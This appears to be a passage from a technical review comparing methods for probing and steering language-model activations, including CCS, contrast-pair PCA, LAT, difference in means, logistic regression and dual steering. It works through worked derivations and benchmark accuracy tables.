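In the example, the difference is (0, 3) for cats and (0, −3) for the sum. The differences should form two clusters, one for each answer (Yes or No), and the task is to find the direction that separates them. The simpler version takes the first principal component of the differences and splits the questions by whether their projection onto it is positive or negative. As in CCS, the sign is arbitrary, so the split doesn't show which group is Yes.

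PCA has a drawback here, because the amount of variance along a direction is partly arbitrary. One could shrink a direction in one layer and enlarge the corresponding weights in the next without changing the model's behaviour. The second version of CRC, bimodal salience search, avoids this by looking for a direction along which the scores form two tight groups, whatever their scale. For a direction $v$ with scores $s_i = v \cdot d_i$, it minimises

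$$L(v) = \frac{\operatorname{var}\{s_i : s_i < 0\} + \operatorname{var}\{s_i : s_i \ge 0\}}{\operatorname{var}\{s_i\}}$$

Scores of −2, −2, 2 and 2 give a loss of 0. The evenly spaced scores −3, −1, 1 and 3 give a loss of (1 + 1)/5, or 0.4. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the loss. This version has no direct solution, so Burns and colleagues ran it from 20 random starts and again kept the result with the lowest loss.

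On average, both versions came within about a point of CCS in their accuracy tests. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and CRC by PCA also agreed on more individual questions than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Following an argument by Scott Emmons, they suggest that the contrast pairs explain much of CCS's performance and that the consistency loss may not matter much. Schouten and Bloem's experiment fits with this, since removing the consistency loss reduced performance only slightly.

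The overlap between the methods shows up in the algebra too. CRC by PCA maximises the sum of the squared scores, which one can expand as

$$\sum_i (v \cdot d_i)^2 = \sum_i (v \cdot \tilde h_i^+)^2 + \sum_i (v \cdot \tilde h_i^-)^2 - 2\sum_i (v \cdot \tilde h_i^+)(v \cdot \tilde h_i^-)$$

The first two sums are large along any direction in which the activations vary a lot, including directions unrelated to the contrast. The last term, including its minus sign, is large and positive only when the two activations in a pair tend to lie on opposite sides of zero. Schouten and Bloem propose maximising this last term alone. This method has an exact solution, so it needs no restarts, and its accuracy was similar to that of CCS.

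Their results also show how the first two sums can cause PCA to find the wrong direction. On the statements about cities, the first principal component was 99% accurate at the answer token. At the full stop after it, the first component was 51% accurate and the second was 97% accurate. The activations still separated true statements from false ones, but they varied more with something other than truth. Schouten and Bloem's method was 99% accurate there.

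### How close CRC is to linear artificial tomography

CRC by PCA and LAT on paired differences are almost the same calculation. CRC may appear to have an extra step, the subtraction of the Yes and No averages, but

$$d_i = (h_i^+ - h_i^-) - (\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

is simply the original difference minus the average difference, and PCA subtracts the average anyway. The step matters for CCS, which gives each activation its own probability, and for bimodal search, which splits the scores at zero. In CRC by PCA it is redundant, apart from an overall rescaling of the two sets that Burns and colleagues consider inessential.

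The methods differ mainly in what they subtract from what:

| | CRC by PCA | LAT for a concept | LAT for a function |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two texts in a pair | One question with each of its two answers | Two different texts in the same template | One response after two different prompts |
| Token | Last token, usually the answer | Last token of the template, before any answer | Every token of the response |
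| Average difference | Removed | Removed, but small if the pairs are in random order | Kept, by reversing every second pair |
| Length of each difference | Left as it is, apart from the overall rescaling | Set to one | Set to one |

Whether to keep or remove the average difference depends on how the pairs are designed. In LAT for a function, the average difference contains the signal, so LAT has to keep it. In CRC, the Yes text comes first in every pair, so the average difference contains the effect of the word "Yes", which CRC is designed to remove. Truth appears in the variation around that average, because Yes is the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Reversing every second pair in CRC would bring back the effect of the word "Yes".

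CRC depends less than LAT on how the prompts word the concept, because a contrast pair need not name any concept beyond the question itself. CRC relies instead on the two answers having opposite truth values, so it only works on questions with two candidate answers. LAT can score any single text placed in its template.

### Two theorems about the CCS loss

Burns and colleagues argued for CCS on the grounds that few features in a language model other than truth are likely to be consistent in the way CCS requires. But Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss does not favour truth over any other yes-or-no feature of the questions.

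Let $f(q)$ be any such feature, equal to 1 or 0 for each question $q$. It could be 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Now take a probe that gives the Yes text a probability of $f(q)$ and the No text a probability of $1 - f(q)$. The first theorem states that this probe has the lowest possible loss and that its answers are exactly $f(q)$. The proof takes two lines:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \bigl(f(q) - (1 - (1 - f(q)))\bigr)^2 = 0$$

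$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\bigl(f(q),\, 1 - f(q)\bigr)^2 = 0$$

The second line holds because $f(q)$ is either 0 or 1. With letter counts, the probe would classify cats as mammals (14 letters in the question) and lions as non-mammals (15 letters), and its loss would be zero. A real CCS probe can only approach zero loss, because its formula never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

The second theorem covers imperfect probes and uses the corrected confidence loss. It shows that any probe can be converted into one that gives any desired set of answers and has the same loss. The new probe keeps the old probe's outputs wherever they already give the desired answer. Everywhere else, it replaces $p^+$ with $1 - p^+$ and $p^-$ with $1 - p^-$.

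This is because the replacement turns the consistency loss, $(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2$, into $(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2$, which has the same value. The confidence loss is the square of the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1 - p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, and the replacement only changes the order of these four values. In the earlier example, the probabilities for cats would change from 0.88 and 0.27 to 0.12 and 0.73. The answer would change from Yes to No, but the corrected loss would remain 0.037.

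The loss allows this because it compares only the Yes and No answers to the same question, never answers to different questions. Reversing the whole probe is the special case in which the answers to all the questions change together. A low loss is therefore not evidence that a probe tracks truth, even if the probe is the best of ten runs.

### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems concern probes in general, meaning any rule that assigns probabilities to texts. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems do not show that a linear probe can express a given feature, or that training will find it.

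Restricting CCS to linear probes rules out many features other than truth. Suppose a model represents whether a question has an even number of letters, and does so in the same way whichever answer follows. This adds the same amount to the Yes score and the No score, so the two probabilities rise and fall together, whereas consistency requires one to rise as the other falls. CCS could pick up letter counts only if the model represented a combination of the letter count and the answer, with one value for "even and Yes" or "odd and No" and another for "even and No" or "odd and Yes". Truth is a combination of this kind, since it depends on whether the answer given matches the correct one. A model has an obvious use for representing truth, but hardly any for combining letter counts with answers.

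This restriction may rule out little on the training questions. Burns and colleagues typically trained on 600 questions, fewer than the number of values in an activation. With more weights than examples, a linear probe could fit almost any set of answers. But a probe that fitted letter counts this way would not give consistent and confident probabilities on new questions, so a low loss on new questions should rule out features that the model doesn't represent in the required form.

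Truth is not the only feature that the model represents in this form. Schouten and Bloem found an example in COPA, a dataset in which the model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The direction their method ranked first tracked whether the chosen answer was pleasant or unpleasant, while the second predicted the correct choice with 70% accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS often tracked the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt. They argue that the outcome depends on the prompt, the model and the training algorithm, and that none of these has a principled reason to favour knowledge.

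Burns and colleagues suggest adding more consistency constraints, such as requiring A to be true whenever "A and B" is true. These could rule out letter counts, which don't respect the logical relations between different questions. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that such constraints would be enough, because the beliefs of a fictional character or a political group can be as logically consistent as the model's own knowledge. Burns has argued that a model will contain only a few features that meet these constraints, so researchers could list them and identify the one that represents what the model knows. Farquhar and colleagues expect many more, since representing what many different people believe helps a model predict text from the internet.

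## Why PCA, difference in means and logistic regression find different directions

PCA, difference in means and logistic regression can return directions tens of degrees apart on the same activations. A simple model of the data explains much of the disagreement. Suppose that half the activations come from true statements and half from false ones, that the class means differ by a vector $d$, and that both classes scatter around their means in the same way. The within-class covariance matrix $S$ describes this scatter. Its diagonal entries give the variance along each axis, and its off-diagonal entries measure how much each pair of axes varies together.

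Difference in means returns $d$ whatever $S$ is, apart from sampling error. The directions found by PCA and logistic regression depend on both $d$ and $S$. PCA favours directions along which the activations vary widely, while logistic regression gives those directions less weight.

### What PCA finds in each kind of pair

Consider the scores along a direction $v$ of length one. Within each class their variance is $v^\top S v$, and the class averages are $v \cdot d$ apart. Now pair the activations at random and subtract. Half the pairs contain two activations from the same class, and the difference between their scores has variance $2v^\top S v$, because independent variances add up. The other half mix the classes, which adds $(v \cdot d)^2$ to the mean square. The average over all pairs is

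$$2\,v^\top S v + \tfrac12 (v\cdot d)^2$$

or $2S + \tfrac12 dd^\top$ in matrix form. The covariance of the original activations is $S + \tfrac14 dd^\top$, exactly half of this, so PCA finds the same direction with random pairs as with no pairs at all. LAT's random pairs for concepts can change the result only through sampling noise and through the step that sets each difference to length one, which these formulas leave out.

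If the researcher pairs a true statement with a false one every time and reverses every second difference, as LAT does for functions, the matrix becomes $2S + dd^\top$, with twice as much weight on $d$. Without the reversals, the average difference is $d$, so PCA subtracts it when centring the data, and only $2S$ remains.

Matching the texts also helps, because subtraction cancels the variation they share. If $C$ is the covariance between the two members of a pair, the matrix becomes $2(S - C) + dd^\top$. This fits Zou and colleagues' finding that pairing can improve results when the two texts differ only in the concept.

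Suppose the classes differ only along a concept axis, with $d = (2, 0)$. Within each class, the variance is 0.25 along that axis and 4 along a nuisance axis, such as topic or length.

| Data given to PCA | Variance along the concept axis | Variance along the nuisance axis | Axis PCA picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 2.5 | 8 | Nuisance |
| Opposite-class pairs, no reversals | 0.5 | 8 | Nuisance |
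| Opposite-class pairs, every second one reversed | 4.5 | 8 | Nuisance |
| The same, with matching that cancels the nuisance | 4.5 | 0 | Concept |

If each class follows a bell curve, a threshold on the concept axis classifies about 98% of these activations correctly. In three of the four cases, PCA still returns a different axis, which classifies them no better than chance.

With reversals, PCA switches to the concept axis once matching cancels about 44% of the nuisance variance. Without them, matching has to cancel about 94%, and even then PCA picks the concept axis only because activations vary a little along it within each class. Scaling each difference to length one can also change a close result. For bell-shaped classes, it would narrowly switch PCA to the concept axis in the third case in the table, but not in the first.

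*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) illustrates the weakness of PCA with an idealised dataset in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus one fixed vector. Difference in means recovers the vector exactly, but the differences have no variance, so their first principal component is undefined. The example is a weaker objection to LAT than it seems, because Im and Li's formula for LAT doesn't reverse the sign of any differences. If some were reversed, the differences would be plus or minus the fixed vector, and PCA would recover it.

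Im and Li also plotted activations from a 7B Llama chat model for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. The positive and negative examples differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one PCA found. The missing reversals could explain this, but so could the fact that the two examples in each pair end in different answer letters. If the desired answer is sometimes A and sometimes B, the letter adds a large difference whose sign varies from pair to pair, and PCA may find the direction of that difference instead.

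Software packages also differ on this point. *EasySteer* (2025), a toolkit for steering, offers two versions of PCA on pairs. One subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both activations, which leaves two equal and opposite vectors, so $d$ survives the centring. The other applies PCA directly to the differences, and a standard PCA routine would then remove $d$ along with the average. The toolkit corrects the sign of the result afterwards, but that can't restore $d$. Two papers that report "PCA on differences" may therefore have used methods that behave quite differently.

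### How logistic regression turns away from other features

Logistic regression uses labels, so it won't pick out an unrelated feature in this way just because that feature has high variance. It can still find a direction other than the one along which a model represents truth. Marks and Tegmark argue this with a hypothetical dataset in which truth and another feature lie along directions that aren't perpendicular. The other feature varies independently of truth, so it doesn't help predict whether a statement is true, but it changes the scores along the truth direction because the two directions overlap.

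If a flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary tilts to reduce interference from the other feature, and the weight vector tilts with it because it is perpendicular to the boundary. The difference-in-means direction doesn't tilt, because the other feature has the same average in both classes and subtracting the means cancels it out.

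Linear discriminant analysis, a method that Ronald Fisher published in 1936, gives an exact formula for the tilt:

$$w = S^{-1} d$$

Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds this direction, given unlimited data, when both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped) and share the covariance $S$. They also describe the formula geometrically, as whitening the space (stretching and squeezing it until each class is equally wide in every direction) and then taking the difference in means in the whitened space.

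Suppose that both axes have variance 1 within each class, that their correlation is 0.9, and that $d = (2, 0)$. This matches the hypothetical dataset, with the other feature lying along the diagonal, 45 degrees from the truth direction. The weights are

$$w = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx (10.5,\; -9.5)$$

which is 42 degrees from the difference in means and almost perpendicular to the diagonal.

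The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, but it gets a large weight because it shows how much of the first coordinate comes from the other feature. For example, if the class means are (1, 0) for "true" and (−1, 0) for "false", the activation (0.5, 1) looks slightly true from its first coordinate alone. But its second coordinate is high, so the other feature has probably raised the first by about 0.9. Without that, the first coordinate would be around −0.4. The weighted score is about −4.2, so the probe correctly favours "false".

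For bell-shaped classes, one can calculate how accurate each method's direction is in this example:

| Method | Direction | Angle from $d$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (1, 0) | 0° | 84% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | (0.74, −0.67) | 42° away from the other feature | 99% |
| PCA on random pairs | (0.86, 0.51) | 30° towards the other feature | 74% |

The tilt raises accuracy from 84% to 99%, but the gain depends on the correlation staying the same. If the correlation vanished in new data, the tilted weights' accuracy would fall to 77%, while difference in means would stay at 84%. Marks and Tegmark therefore apply the correction only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, and otherwise use the plain difference in means.

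### Noise and penalties

Dividing by the covariance also makes a probe sensitive to noise. Along an axis where activations hardly vary, even a tiny difference between the class averages earns a large weight, and in a finite sample such differences arise by chance. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse this for regression probes, which predict a number instead of a class. On each principal component of the activations, the fitted weight is

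$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda / n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. Without a penalty, the weight that pure noise earns grows without limit as the variance shrinks. A very large penalty makes the denominator nearly equal for all components, so the weights line up with the covariance between the activations and the target.

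If we code false as 0 and true as 1, the covariance with the target in this formula is proportional to $d$. A regression probe without a penalty then points in the direction of linear discriminant analysis, and its direction approaches the difference in means as the penalty grows. In the example with correlation 0.9, the angle from $d$ falls from 42 degrees with no penalty to 24 degrees when $\lambda/n$ is 1, and to 5 degrees when it is 9. Logistic regression has no simple formula, but Im and Li show that its first training step from zero points close to the difference in means and that later steps can move away from it. The penalty and the length of training may therefore affect the direction as much as the choice of method does.

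Emneby and colleagues tested their theory on 8,000 activations from layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, with a person's year of birth as the target. As a reference, they trained another direction on the model's behaviour, so that copying the component along it from one person's activation to another's would shift the predicted decade to match. The probe without a penalty was 85 degrees from this reference, and the variance along it was only 0.02. The best ridge probe was 26 degrees away, with a variance of 3.8. It largely ignored a component with a variance of 25,570, so it wasn't simply following variance. However, they chose the ridge penalty by how the probe affected the model's output, which accounts for part of its agreement with the reference.

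In Llama, testing on new examples revealed the unpenalised probe's flaw, as its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. The same test did not reveal the flaw in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. There, the unpenalised probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's error on new examples, yet changing activations along its direction had almost no effect on the output. A probe can therefore predict new examples well even if the model doesn't use its direction. The theory covers only regression probes, and Emneby and colleagues leave a logistic version to future work.

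The directions can also be very close. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures the cosine similarity between the logistic regression and difference in means directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Averaged over layers, it was 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model, 0.98 for compassion in a Qwen model and 0.94 for honesty in Llama. For honesty in Qwen it was 0.80, an angle of about 37 degrees. The paper attributes this lower value to greater overlap between the classes, which it says makes the boundary rotate to improve accuracy. Overlap alone doesn't cause rotation in the simple model, since halving $d$ halves $S^{-1}d$ without turning it. But a smaller gap between the means makes both estimates more sensitive to noise, which could account for some of the difference.

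*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides evidence on noise by training each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions and comparing the two least similar versions. Their median cosine similarity was 0.82 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B, while for the difference in means it was 0.99 in both models. The paper also multiplies each probe's weights by the covariance of the activations, a correction from brain imaging that produces an "activation pattern". This pattern was as stable as the difference in means. In the simple model, the multiplication exactly undoes the tilt and returns a multiple of $d$.

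### Why a good reading direction may push the wrong way

Steering with a tilted vector changes more than the concept. In the example with correlation 0.9, suppose we scale each vector, as Marks and Tegmark do, so that adding it gives the average false activation the same probe score as the average true one. The difference-in-means vector is then $(2, 0)$, and the linear discriminant analysis vector is about $(1.1, -1.0)$. The second vector amounts to a full step along the truth direction plus a push of about one standard deviation against the other feature. Its negative weight corrects for that feature when the vector is used to read activations, but adding the vector to an activation changes the feature itself, or at least whatever later layers read along that direction.

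Whether this does harm depends on how the later layers read truth, which the researcher usually doesn't know. Nora Belrose addressed this uncertainty in a post on the blog of EleutherAI, an AI research group. Belrose assumes that the model reads the concept with some unknown linear predictor, $\beta \cdot h$ plus a constant. The predictor need not match the researcher's labels well, but it must predict them better than a constant would. Belrose proves that any such predictor satisfies

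$$\beta \cdot d > 0$$

The proof is by contradiction. If $\beta \cdot d$ is zero or negative, the average score of the true statements is no higher than that of the false ones. For the usual loss functions, replacing all the scores in a class with their average can't increase the loss, and replacing both averages with one common value can't increase it either. The predictor is therefore no better than a constant, which contradicts the assumption.

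Adding the difference in means therefore always moves the model's reading in the intended direction. No other direction has this guarantee, because $\beta$ can have a component of any size perpendicular to $d$. In the example, suppose the model reads truth along $(1, 2)$, which is only about 63% accurate but still better than guessing. Moving one unit along the difference in means raises the model's truth score by 1, while moving one unit along the tilted direction lowers it by about 0.6.

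This worst-case guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, which could be very small, and it assumes that the model reads the concept linearly. In the example, if the later layers used the best possible classifier, the most efficient push would be along that classifier's weights, and difference in means would have only 74% as much effect for the same distance. Difference in means is the safer choice when one doesn't know how the model reads the concept, but it may not be the strongest. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) found that logistic regression was better for reading and difference in means was better for steering on two behaviours, but that the pattern reversed on a third.

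A later post on EleutherAI's blog extends the result to erasing a concept so that no linear probe can recover it. Removing the component along $d$ is enough, because it makes the class means equal, and then no linear predictor can beat a constant one. In the example, this reduces the best linear probe to chance. Removing the component along the tilted weights would leave a direction along which a probe is about 69% accurate.

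Im and Li offer a simpler argument for difference in means. They prove that adding the average difference to the negative activations brings them closer to their positive partners, in mean squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. This follows from the fact that an average minimises squared error. The proof concerns only the distance between activations, so it doesn't show that the model's output will change as intended.

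### Weights and displacements

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that probe weights and steering vectors are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length. A steering vector is a displacement from one activation to another, while probe weights are a rule for turning an activation into a score.

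The difference is like that between a shopping basket and a price list. If a shop switches from kilograms to grams, the quantities in the basket become a thousand times larger and the prices a thousand times smaller, while the bill stays the same. Likewise, if an invertible matrix $A$ changes the coordinates of the activations, then

$$h \to Ah, \qquad v \to Av, \qquad w \to (A^{-1})^\top w$$

where $v$ is a displacement and $w$ a set of weights. The score $w \cdot h$ doesn't change. But adding $w$ to an activation is like adding prices to quantities, and the effect depends on the units. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for converting weights into displacements works for every choice of coordinates. One first has to choose an inner product, which defines lengths and angles.

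PCA needs that choice because variance depends on the units, but difference in means doesn't. Bimodal salience search avoids this drawback of PCA. In the first example, measuring the nuisance axis in units ten times as large would cut its variance from 8 to 0.08, and PCA would then pick the concept axis in all four cases. Linear discriminant analysis gives the same scores in any coordinates, but adding a penalty on large weights removes this property. The angles between probe weights and differences in means reported above also depend on the coordinates.

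Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has definite coordinates, so its angles and lengths are facts about that model. But they argue that researchers need to show these facts are stable across training runs before drawing more general conclusions from them. How strong their argument is also depends on where the activations come from. Inside an attention head, transforming two of the intermediate vectors by any invertible matrix and its inverse doesn't change the output, so angles there can be arbitrary. That transformation doesn't affect the residual stream, where most probes operate. Rotations do affect it, but they change probe weights and displacements in the same way. Adding probe weights to the residual stream therefore isn't a mathematical error in itself, but it assumes that ordinary distance is the right measure of how much one has changed the model.

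### Dual steering

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, propose a different measure of distance, based on the model's output. They work with the final vector $\lambda$, the activation after the last layer. Each token $y$ has an output vector $\gamma_y$, and its probability is proportional to $e^{\lambda \cdot \gamma_y}$. They treat two final vectors as close if the token probabilities they produce have a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

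Every $\lambda$ has a counterpart $\phi(\lambda)$, the average of all the output vectors weighted by their current probabilities. Ordinary steering adds the probe's weights $\beta$ to $\lambda$, which Park and colleagues call a "type mismatch". Their method, dual steering, adds the weights to $\phi$ and looks for the $\lambda$ that corresponds to the result:

$$\phi(\lambda_{\text{new}}) = \phi(\lambda_{\text{old}}) + t\beta$$

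Here $t$ sets the strength. A small example with invented vectors shows the effect. Suppose a model completes "He is my" with the token "father", "mother" or "friend", and we want to change "father" to "mother" without affecting "friend". Let the output vectors be (−1, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (0, 1) for "friend". A perfect probe for the change has weights (2, 0).

| | "father" | "mother" | "friend" |
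|---|---|---|---|
| Start, $\lambda = (-2, 0)$ | 87% | 2% | 12% |
| Halfway with ordinary steering, $\lambda = (0, 0)$ | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Halfway with dual steering, $\lambda \approx (0, -1.3)$ | 44% | 44% | 12% |

Ordinary steering changes only the first coordinate of $\lambda$, and "friend" gains probability because the other two tokens are both weak at the halfway point. The second coordinate of $\phi$ is the probability of "friend". Dual steering keeps that probability fixed because the probe has zero weight on it. This requires changing the second coordinate of $\lambda$, which we couldn't tell from the probe's weights alone.

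Park and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. Of all the final vectors with a given probe score, dual steering finds the one whose output distribution departs least from the original. If the outputs also divide neatly into pairs such as "father" and "mother" plus unrelated tokens, it disturbs everything outside the concept as little as possible. In practice the method takes many small steps $\Delta\lambda$, and at each one it solves

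$$\operatorname{Cov}[\gamma \mid \lambda]\,\Delta\lambda = \varepsilon\beta$$

where the matrix is the covariance of the output vectors under the current probabilities and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the step. When the model is nearly certain of one token, this covariance is close to zero in many directions and the equation may have no solution. Park and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the diagonal.

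They tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B, a language model, and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches images to text. One Gemma prompt ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and they aimed to change the next verb to the third person. Ordinary steering along the way moved much of the probability to unrelated tokens such as "to", while dual steering moved it directly from "maintain" to "maintains". Across the concepts they tried, both methods achieved the intended change, but dual steering disturbed other outputs less.

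These experiments don't directly test the weights of logistic regression, because Park and colleagues used differences in means as their probes, calculated from either the final vectors or their counterparts $\phi$. A difference in means of the final vectors is an actual displacement, so one would expect ordinary steering with it to keep the total probability of the paired tokens fairly steady, and it often did. But it still changed the ranking of unrelated outputs more than dual steering did.

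The theorem also assumes that the probe gives the right probability for every possible final vector, including ones far from its training data, which real probes are unlikely to do. Both the theory and the experiments cover only the final vector, but most steering takes place in the middle layers, where activations still go through many computations before the output. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of those layers to future research.

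## Accuracy against labelled answers

PCA, difference in means and logistic regression can find very different directions, but for reading a model this matters only if it changes how many answers they get right, which researchers can measure on questions with known answers. The earliest tests, from 2022 and 2023, mostly compared CCS and LAT with the model's own answers. Later tests compared LAT and PCA with supervised probes, which did much better.

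### CCS against the model's own answers

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, using six language models that are small by today's standards. The tasks included judging whether a review was positive, sorting news by topic, choosing the ending of a story and answering questions about a passage. They averaged the results over about nine prompt wordings.

Burns and colleagues used the model's zero-shot answer as their baseline. This is the answer with the higher probability when the prompt contains no worked examples. Models often give one answer word a higher probability regardless of the question, so they moved the threshold until half the answers fell on each side. This calibration raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%, but it works only because the datasets contain equal numbers of each answer. For an upper bound, they trained logistic regression with labels on both activations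 from each contrast pair.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | CRC by PCA | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 65.3% | 90.5% |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

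The means leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

On average, CCS was four points more accurate than the calibrated answers. Most of this gain came from T5, where CCS was almost 13 points ahead. Over the other four models the average gain was under two points, and on RoBERTa CCS did worse than the model's own answers. But CCS's accuracy varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for the calibrated answers.

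The gap between CCS and logistic regression is much larger, at 12.5 points. Both methods used the same activations, so a linear probe could have recovered a lot of information that CCS missed. CCS seems to be limited by what it optimises, and more unlabelled data would probably not have helped much. It scored 71.5% when trained on all ten datasets at once and 71.8% when trained only on Amazon reviews and tested on the other datasets.

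The small gap between CRC by PCA and CCS fits Scott Emmons's argument that CCS's accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs. A direct test would also need to run PCA on activations without contrast pairs and measure how far accuracy falls. The larger gap on T0, where CRC by PCA was 12 points behind CCS, is consistent with Emmons's argument. Bimodal salience search, the other version of CRC, reached 79.0% on T0 with the same pairs, so the pairs contained the information and PCA missed it.

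### LAT against prompting and CCS

In 2023, Zou and colleagues compared LAT with few-shot prompting, which puts several worked examples in the prompt before the question. They tested LLaMA-2 models of three sizes on five multiple-choice benchmarks. LAT found its direction from the same number of examples as the prompt contained, then picked the answer with the highest score.

| Benchmark | Few-shot, average of three models | LAT, average of three models | Few-shot, 70B | LAT, 70B |
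|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 48.4% | 59.2% | 51.6% | 62.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.9% | 68.7% | 78.5% | 75.1% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 84.6% | 86.4% | 88.7% | 92.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 59.9% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 79.9% |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 49.5% | 60.3% | 52.4% | 72.1% |

Averaged over the three models, LAT was ahead on every benchmark, by about six points overall. It was behind in two of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 3.4 points on CommonsenseQA with the 70B model and by 0.3 points on RACE with the 7B model.

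LAT's largest gains over few-shot prompting may be partly due to a weak baseline. On RACE, few-shot accuracy rose only from 46.2% with the 7B model to 52.4% with the 70B model, while LAT's rose from 45.9% to 72.1%. A model ten times as large should understand a passage much better, so few-shot prompting probably understated the larger model's ability.

Results on TruthfulQA support this suspicion. In the version Zou and colleagues used, the model has to pick the one true answer from several. The standard method, which picks the answer with the highest probability, had an average accuracy of 32.3% across the three LLaMA-2 chat models. Asking the model to rate how truthful each answer was, using one of seven set expressions, raised the average to 47.2%. LAT reached between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on which examples were used to find the direction. Asking about truthfulness directly therefore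 closed more than half of the gap between the standard method and LAT, without access to the model's activations.

LAT's advantage over this stronger baseline varied with the model. Asking the 7B model about truthfulness hardly helped, giving 32.2% accuracy, while LAT reached at least 55%. With the 13B model, LAT did slightly worse than asking when its direction came from science questions (49.6% against 50.3%), and up to four points better when it came from other examples.

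Zou and colleagues also compared LAT with CCS on DeBERTa, using six of the datasets from the 2022 tests. LAT averaged 82% accuracy and CCS averaged 69%. The difference was largest on COPA (90% against 61%) and smallest on QNLI (70% against 68%), which tests whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

This comparison changes several things at once. Zou and colleagues took the CCS figures from the earlier paper but gave LAT new prompts, which named a concept suited to each task, such as plausibility or entailment. They read the activation at the token for that concept, while CCS had read the last token. The layers probably differed as well. CRC by PCA, which is calculated in almost the same way as LAT, did slightly worse than CCS on DeBERTa over all ten datasets, so the prompts and the choice of token probably explain much of the 13-point gap.

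### Whether an ordinary classifier would do as well

In *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering*, Ryan Greenblatt objected that a linear classifier trained on labelled examples is a more obvious rival for LAT than few-shot prompting or CCS. Such classifiers are the usual way to read a concept from activations, and they are much older than LAT. Greenblatt noted that Zou and colleagues did compare the two on the utility scenarios, and that the classifier read the concept just as well. He acknowledged that one experiment is limited evidence, but Zou and colleagues gave no clear case where earlier classifiers failed and LAT succeeded.

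LAT may still need fewer examples than a supervised probe. A logistic regression with thousands of weights can easily overfit a handful of activations, while LAT gave useful directions from as few as five examples. Greenblatt accepted that LAT might be more efficient with examples but doubted that this matters much for reading. That seems right for familiar concepts, since a researcher can usually collect or generate a few hundred labelled texts easily. The few-shot comparison also doesn't show that LAT needs fewer examples, because it includes no supervised probe trained on the same few examples.

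A lack of labels is a better reason to use LAT or CCS, because more effort won't produce reliable labels for questions that nobody can answer. Working without labels might lower accuracy by about 12.5 points, the gap between CCS and logistic regression.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison of supervised and unsupervised methods in *AXBENCH*. They used two instruction-tuned models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and read activations at two layers of each. They tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of the four model-layer combinations.

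Each concept had 144 training examples. In half of them, GPT-4o mini answered an instruction and worked the concept into its response. The other half were ordinary responses from the Gemma model. The test set had about 72 more examples per concept, including some deliberately difficult negatives that used a related word in another sense. For a concept about river banks, a difficult negative could mention a savings bank.

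Every method scored each token, and Wu and colleagues combined these scores into one for the whole text. They describe using the highest token score in one part of the paper and the average in another. They then calculated an AUROC for each concept.

| Method | Labels for training | Mean AUROC | Range over the four settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.921–0.955 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.933–0.946 |
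| Asking a language model to rate the text | No | 0.929 | 0.910–0.943 |
| Bag-of-words | Yes | 0.914 | 0.904–0.931 |
| LAT | No | 0.712 | 0.572–0.809 |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | 0.695 | 0.631–0.755 |
| PCA | No | 0.652 | 0.559–0.714 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to break activations down into many separate features. The linear probe is logistic regression. Its accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of difference in means, so the angle between their directions had little effect on average accuracy here.

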